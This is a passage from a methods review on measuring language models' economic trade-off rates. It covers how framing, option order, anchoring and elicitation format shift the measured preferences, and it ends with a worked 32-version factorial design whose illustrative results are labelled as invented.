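Reframing can also change how much money a model gives up for fairness. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and other economists at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford had open models divide a sum between themselves and another party. Most of the models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and most offered close to half. When the researchers hid the social setting, for example by presenting the task as a currency exchange, the models kept more. Switching from first to third person also produced systematic differences.

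The study summarises such choices with a standard model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. Suppose a player keeps a share x of the money, where x is at least one half. The player's utility is then

x − β(2x − 1),

where 2x − 1 is the player's lead over the other party and β is how much the player dislikes being ahead. This β is a trade-off rate, because it says how much of its own money the player would give up to reduce its lead by one unit.

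Keeping one more unit changes utility by 1 − 2β, so a player splits the money equally if β is above 0.5 and keeps all of it if β is below 0.5. A fall in the rate from 0.55 to 0.45, a factor of only 0.82, moves the player from an equal split to keeping everything. Cook and colleagues allow for randomness in the choices, which makes the change more gradual, but a small change in the rate can still change the split a lot.

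Reframing the choice as a currency exchange also changes what it seems to be about. Keeping most of the money can be unfair to a recipient, while looking for the best exchange deal normally isn't, so a model that behaves differently in the two settings may be applying ordinary social rules. Switching between first and third person is closer to a pure change of wording.

### Why the studies disagree

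The table puts the main results on one scale. The fourth column shows the highest rate among the models divided by the lowest, using the original version of each question. A "no" in the last column means that the factor was calculated by dividing rates that the study reports.

| Rate | What changed | Shift factor | Highest / lowest model | New facts? | Factor stated by the study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
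| Hour's wait (Cedro and colleagues) | Third to first person | 0.37 to 6.0 | 55 | Hardly | No |
| Hour's wait | Reasoning before the answer | 0.96 down to 0.07 or less | 55 | No | No |
| Hour's wait | English to French | 1.4 to 11 | 55 | Perhaps | No |
| Hotel club access (Reusens and colleagues) | Order of the rooms | 0.82 to 1.09 | 2.2 | No | No |
| Harbour view | Longer description | Almost 2 to over 4 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
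| Hotel club access | Three expensive past choices | 6.4 to 10 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hour of flight time (Mohammadi) | Ten small edits, all combinations | 0.77 to 1.4 | 1.2 | No | No |
| Hour of flight time | Budget-conscious persona | 0.49 to 0.76 | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| Review point (*PriceBench*) | Client description, Gemma2 9B | 3.1 | 16 | Some | No |
| Review point | Reasoning before the answer, Phi-4 Mini | 0.14 | 16 | No | No |

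The kind of change explains much of the disagreement. Changing names, punctuation or the order of the rooms mostly moved rates by less than a factor of 1.5. Adding past choices or richer descriptions moved them by factors of 2 to 10, often for good reason. Among changes that added no facts, some of the largest shifts came from asking the model to reason first, which changes how it reaches an answer. The clearer question about human lives moved GPT-4o's rate for American lives by a factor of 3.75, but this shift is hard to classify because the two sides dispute whether the new wording added a fact.

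The studies also report different quantities. We can split the logarithm of a measured rate into three parts:

ln(rate) = the model's usual level + the wording's common effect + the model's own reaction to the wording.

The common effect multiplies every model's rate by the same factor, so it changes the rates but not their order. Only differences in how individual models react can change the order. In *PriceBench*, the client description raised the price of a review point in every model tested. This was mainly a common effect, so the ranking stayed the same even though one price tripled. First-person wording had almost no common effect on the price of waiting, but it had large effects on individual models.

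One study can therefore report stable signs or rankings while another reports unstable trade-off rates from the same data. Fish and colleagues recommend using scores like theirs mainly to rank models. They leave open how well the interest rates themselves carry over to other contexts.

Some models were more stable than others, but none was stable everywhere. Llama 3.3 70B had the steadiest price for waiting in English and the least steady prices for hotel features. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the steadiest in the hotel study, yet a user's past choices multiplied its price for club access by ten. Among newer models, one paraphrase pushed Mistral-Large-3's price for an hour to the study's $25 limit in every country, and Muse Glimmer's price for an hour of flight time depended on wording more than any other model's in its study.

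Whether a shift matters depends on the size of the difference being measured. A threefold shift can't close the sixteenfold gap between the highest and lowest rates in *PriceBench*. But the four models in Mohammadi's flight questions are within a factor of 1.2 of one another, and small edits alone make Muse Glimmer's price range from $47 to $86 an hour. Its price is the highest of the four under the original wording, but under some other wordings it falls below the original prices of the other three.

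## Which design controls reduce the shifts, and what do they cost?

Few controls remove an artifact, but separate prompts and a clearly stated opportunity cost can, because they eliminate its cause. Swapping the option order or varying the wording leaves the cause in place and averages over its effects. Wide ranges and preregistration only show how much a rate depends on the design.

| Control | What it targets | Effect on the shift | Main cost |
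|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | Influence of other stakes in view | Removes it | More calls, and nothing for the model to compare |
| Stating what happens to the rejected option | Guesses about the opportunity cost | Removes it | May change the question |
| Both option orders | Preference for a position or letter | Averages over it | Twice the calls, and a stuck model can look indifferent |
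| Several wordings per frame | Quirks of one phrasing | Averages over it | Experts must check every wording |
| Random first offers | Pull of the first value | Averages over it | Pulls rates towards the middle of the starting values |
| Wide, log-spaced stakes | Switch points outside the range | Reveals it | Many calls with predictable answers |
| A "no preference" answer | Forced choices | Reveals it | Fewer usable answers |
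| Preregistration | Selective reporting | Reveals it | Less freedom to repair a bad prompt |

### Option order

Language models often favour an option because of its position or its letter. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts. Position alone decided 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. The bias can also change from run to run. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in a repeat on the same day, so researchers can't measure the bias once and subtract it from later results.

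Option order can change a model's responses to individual items even when the average barely moves. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using a single fixed order changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of items flipped between an answer and an abstention when the order changed.

In the $30 question from the dispute over human lives, GPT-4o-mini chose the money 68% of the time when the money was option B, but chose to save the person 99.999% of the time when the person was option B. This is an extreme example of an order effect, but Mazeika couldn't reproduce it, so it is only an illustration.

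Averaging the two shares gives 34% for taking the money, which looks like a mild preference for saving the life. But if the letter B only adds a constant to the log-odds, the log-odds should be averaged instead. The log-odds of taking the money are 0.75 in one order and −11.51 in the other, and their average of −5.4 corresponds to a probability of about 0.5%, an overwhelming preference for saving the life.

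After critics posted examples of order effects, Mazeika and colleagues added an appendix defending their practice of pooling answers from both orders. They argue that order effects express indifference, because a model allowed to answer only "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference and may settle on always answering "A". In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. At $1,000 it took the car, and at $10,000 it took the money in both orders. At $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders, so its choice changed with the order.

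They also fitted utilities with and without pooling the orders. Pooling gave markedly better predictions of choices left out of the fit, across a wide range of models. Other research also found that order mainly affects the answer when the choice is close. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured a model's certainty by showing it each option alone, then shuffled the options. The answer changed on more than a third of questions when certainty was below 0.8, but on only 7% when it was 0.999 or higher.

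A simple habit of favouring "A" could also explain this evidence, so it doesn't show that models use a letter to signal indifference. Such a habit would decide choices between options of similar value, and pooling the two orders would cancel it and improve the fit. It could also explain the car example, where GPT-4o switched to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 when the money came first, and between $3,000 and $10,000 when it came second. The two switch points could therefore differ by a factor of up to 10. If GPT-4o valued $3,000 and the car exactly equally, a small increase to $3,100 should make it choose the money in both orders.

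Researchers often don't need to know which explanation is right to estimate a rate. Averaging the two orders is sound if position adds the same amount to the log-odds at every stake and each order has a switch point within the range. If a model switches at €5 in one order and €20 in the other, the pooled switch point is the geometric mean, €10. The pooled slope is still too shallow. With a slope of k = 4 in each order, the pooled curve at €10 is as flat as a single curve with k = 0.9, so researchers should estimate the slope separately for each order.

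Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure position bias more directly by putting the same investment portfolio under both labels, so any departure from an even split must come from the label or its position. This test gave one of the weakest results for the 12 models they tested. Their regression for choices between different portfolios includes a constant for the first option, which keeps a fixed position bias out of the estimated trade-off between return and risk.

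Averaging across the two answer orders misleads when a researcher takes a 50% share as evidence of a balanced view. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 value dilemmas and collected 20 answers per dilemma in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Because each side was labelled "B" in half the trials, its averaged share is 50%, the same as for a model with no preference between them.

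The researchers call an item position-locked if the majority letter is the same in both orders. Opus was locked on 61% of the dilemmas through a subscription command-line client, 39% through Anthropic's API, and 22% through the API with reasoning allowed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on 100% through a restricted client and 22% with reasoning. An indifferent model would appear locked on about 34% of items by chance, so only a share well above that is evidence of a lock.

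Many of the original 50% shares are therefore weak evidence of what these models would choose in another setup. A defender of the indifference argument could reply that a model has no preference until it reasons. Won and colleagues don't claim that the reasoned answers are the true ones. They recommend reporting the share of locked items beside every average and analysing the other items separately. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (always the same side), Opus scored 0.17 on its locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the rest.

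Varying the stake makes a complete lock easy to spot. If a model answers "B" at every stake, the averaged curve is flat at 50%, though software may still return a switch point. No control can recover a rate from such answers. Llama 3.2 3B showed this kind of lock in the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues, where it always took the first room.

Offering a "no preference" answer would test the indifference argument. If the argument is right, models should choose that answer for the same pairs on which order decides their choice. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models answered "equal preference" or "depends" in 48% to 100% of stated-preference questions. Some models were neutral so often that the researchers couldn't construct complete rankings. Adding a neutral option may barely change the balance among the remaining answers. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found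 that it rarely shifted preferences by more than five percentage points.

### Taking the cause out of the prompt

Separate prompts require more calls and can make a model's answers less consistent, because the model can't compare the options. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for the probability of a statement B and of "B and A", which can't be more likely than B alone. In four of six model setups, the probability of "B and A" relative to B was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher in separate prompts than in a joint one. Separate prompts are still better for measuring a waiting-time rate, because seeing the other offers might distort the answer.

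Stating the opportunity cost removed about 72% of the gap between American and Japanese lives in the critic's test. It also removed the order effect from the $30 question. When each option stated whether the person lived or died, GPT-4o-mini saved the life more than 99.9% of the time in both orders. The drawback, which Mazeika raised, is that making the prompt more explicit may change the question. Information cards have a similar problem, because they add facts that favour one option.

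Telling a model to ignore an anchor takes less effort but is less reliable. Jhang, Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even with such instructions or step-by-step reasoning. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, so newer models may need the instruction less.

Jhang's own test of an ignore instruction concerned hindsight. The models learned how a situation had turned out and then estimated what they would have predicted. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, the estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort. The instruction didn't restore the original forecasts, though. In four setups, estimates made with it were lower on average than forecasts made without knowing the outcome. Leaving an irrelevant number out of the prompt avoids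 the need for an ignore instruction.

### Asking for several estimates

Another popular remedy is to ask for several answers at once and average them. Jhang tested it in a study of about 32,000 calls. The first part used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. It compared a prompt asking for a single number with one asking for five estimates and weights adding up to 1, from which a program calculated the weighted mean.

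For anchoring, Jhang used 50 factual quantities. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the anchor either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. Jhang's anchoring index uses logarithms:

index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

The two anchors differ by a factor of 2.25, so the shift factor is 2.25 raised to the power of the index. With random anchors, the remedy had opposite effects on two models:

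| Model | Index, one estimate | Shift factor | Index, five estimates | Shift factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 2.15 | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 1.17 |

Asking for five estimates reduced the shift in the model that anchored heavily but increased it in gpt-oss-120b, which had barely shifted before. These results are descriptive, not preregistered confirmations. Three other setups already gave too many of the true values for a formal anchoring test.

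Jhang ran 45 preregistered tests, covering four kinds of judgement in five of the six setups. Eleven gave a result that held up after allowing for missing answers. Only one was clearly larger than the smallest effect Jhang had decided in advance would matter, and it was harmful. It came from a task in which a model reads that an outcome has occurred and should then rate it as nearly certain. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error on this task by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points. None of the tests of status quo labels and preselected defaults confirmed an effect.

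A later part of the study separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. In one task, four models received the success rates or the failure rates of the same two groups and had to work out the overall success rate. In another, they had to update a probability given new evidence. The table shows average results in percentage points.

| Prompt | Gap between success and failure wording | Error when updating a probability |
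|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Several estimates | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Several estimates with weights | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Asking for several estimates nearly closed the framing gap but made the updating worse. Asking for weights on those estimates made both the gap and the updating worse. Averaging the same estimates with equal weights changed the results by less than 0.1 points, so the weighted averaging itself did not cause the problem.

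Arithmetic worked best because these questions have answers that a model can calculate. No formula gives the price of an hour's wait, so we cannot tell whether the lower prices that Cedro and colleagues obtained with reasoning are better.

Jhang also replaced the 0–100 answer scale with shorter ones. When the prompt gave percentages, the models repeated one of the prompt's numbers, a visible sign of anchoring, in 31% of answers on the long scale and in 1% to 2% on scales ending at 13 or 15. But the models' average error rose by about 7 percentage points on the shorter scales.

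### Several wordings per frame

An experiment with only one gain wording and one loss wording can't separate the effect of the frame from the effects of those particular sentences. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses many versions of factual questions about law, finance and medicine, along with instructions for simulated robots. The questions name either the right answer or a wrong one, in phrasings such as "Is this A?" and "This is A, correct?", with or without a negation or a leading premise. These variations turned 756 cases into 54,756 questions.

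Nine open models answered the text questions. Their average accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 52% to 61%, but no model answered every version of even one case correctly. This is partly because each case had about 63 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get every version right in only 4% of cases. With multiple choice, the models got every version right in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases.

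Most models were also more accurate when the correct answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". In a waiting-time experiment where "Yes" accepts the offer, a bias towards "Yes" would lower the asking price. Researchers could balance this by asking in half of the prompts whether to turn the offer down.

The equivalent of this strict scoring for a trade-off rate is the share of wordings under which a conclusion holds, for example that a wait for food is worse than a wait for an appointment. Mohammadi's audit of 1,024 wordings shows that a computer can generate small edits. Larger rewordings need a person to check that the facts stay the same. In Framing QA, domain experts accepted or rejected every candidate rewording.

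### Stakes, first offers and preregistration

A wide range of stakes makes it less likely that a switch point falls outside the range, and reporting any that still do as bounds keeps readers from mistaking the end of the range for a measured switch point. But a wide range also puts more of the calls at stakes far from the switch point, which give little information about its location. With a slope of 4, stakes within a factor of two of the switch point supply about 88% of that information. If 20 stakes run from €3 to €300 in equal steps on a log scale, only five or six are that close.

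Random first offers are useful in a step-by-step search, where every experiment has to start somewhere. They don't cancel anchoring, though. Suppose the measured price is

(unanchored price)^(1 − γ) × (first offer)^γ,

where γ is the strength of the anchor. With γ = 0.2, an unanchored price of €12 and first offers centred on €30, the average comes out at €14.40. The starting values still pull the result up, only now towards their middle. Because the first offers vary, however, a regression of the logarithm of the price on the logarithm of the first offer can estimate γ and correct for it.

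Preregistration makes selective reporting easier to detect, though it doesn't change the model's answers. In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rule for handling refusals and the number of prompts tried in pilot tests. These details matter because another run takes seconds and costs cents, and 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment supported almost any conclusion, depending on the version. The evidence that preregistration works comes from research on people, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. A researcher who preregisters a single prompt will still measure a rate that depends on that prompt.

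### A design with 32 versions

One experiment can combine most of these controls. Suppose an assistant model has to choose between waiting an hour for x euros and leaving. Researchers could vary five features of the prompt:

| Feature | First version (z = −½) | Second version (z = +½) |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Receive x by waiting | Forfeit x by leaving |
| Notation | "12 euros" | "twelve euros" |
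| Range | Four other offers in view, up to €30 | Four other offers in view, up to €300 |
| First value | Queue ticket number 10 | Queue ticket number 100 |
| Order | Waiting is option A | Waiting is option B |

All combinations make 2⁵ = 32 versions, or cells. Each cell uses the same 20 stakes from €3 to €300, rounded to whole euros, with ten answers per stake. That makes 32 × 20 × 10 = 6,400 calls, compared with the 500 that Cedro and colleagues used for one wording. If P is the share of answers that choose to wait, the model to fit is

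logit P = k(ln x − μ − Σ δⱼzⱼ).

The switch point in any one cell is exp(μ + Σ δⱼzⱼ). Each zⱼ is −½ in half the cells and +½ in the other half, so the shifts cancel across the design and the geometric mean of the 32 switch points is exp(μ), the central rate. Moving feature j from its first version to its second multiplies the switch point by exp(δⱼ), which is that feature's shift factor. Order also gets its own shift factor, similar to the critic's proposal to treat the favoured position as one of the outcomes and estimate its value.

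Standard software fits this as an ordinary logistic regression,

logit P = α + β ln x + Σ γⱼzⱼ,

where k = β, μ = −α/β and δⱼ = −γⱼ/β. Suppose it returns α = −11.98, β = 4 and a coefficient of −1.62 for range. The central rate is then exp(11.98/4) = €20 an hour, and the shift factor for range is exp(1.62/4) = 1.5. Since these are ratios of coefficients, their error bars have to reflect the uncertainty in both. Buchanan and Foster use the delta method for this, a standard approximation that becomes unreliable when the denominator is close to zero.

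The full set of invented results might look like this:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Central rate | €20.00 | €19.47 to €20.55 |
| Frame | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Notation | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.11 |
| Range | 1.50 | 1.42 to 1.58 |
| First value | 1.25 | 1.18 to 1.32 |
| Order | 1.20 | 1.14 to 1.27 |

A short report could read: "The central rate is €20 an hour, and the rates from the 32 versions range from €11.64 to €34.37." The range is as important as the central rate, because the interval of €19.47 to €20.55 covers only the randomness in the model's answers to these particular prompts. The central rate also depends on the versions chosen, and a ticket numbered 1,000 might well have changed it.

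Suppose another team uses all 6,400 calls on one prompt, which happens to be the version with the lowest rate. They would report €11.64 with an interval of €11.33 to €11.96. More calls would narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to €20. In this example, the standard deviation of the 32 rates is about 20 times the standard error that the team would calculate.

The same problem applies to wordings that the design leaves out. Suppose the rates from equally good paraphrases of the prompt have a standard deviation of 20%. With only one paraphrase, the real standard error of the central rate is also about 20%, although the software's estimate is 1.4%. Replacing the ten answers per stake with two answers to each of five paraphrases lowers the real standard error to about 9% with the same number of calls. Researchers then need to resample whole paraphrases instead of single answers to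 get an accurate error bar.

The statistical model assumes that the features act independently and leave the slope unchanged. The features might instead interact, for example if loss wording matters only when waiting comes first. The 32 cells provide enough data to check this by adding a term for each pair of features. Fitting a separate slope for each frame would show whether the wording also makes the language model less decisive. Because every stake appears in both orders, researchers can also count how often the language model chooses the same letter when the options are swapped.

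A smaller design uses only the 16 cells with an even number of second versions and needs 3,200 calls. It can estimate all five shift factors and their pairwise interactions, as long as interactions among three or more features are negligible. The intervals around the shift factors widen from about ±5% to ±8% but are still narrow enough to detect every shift in the example except the one for notation.
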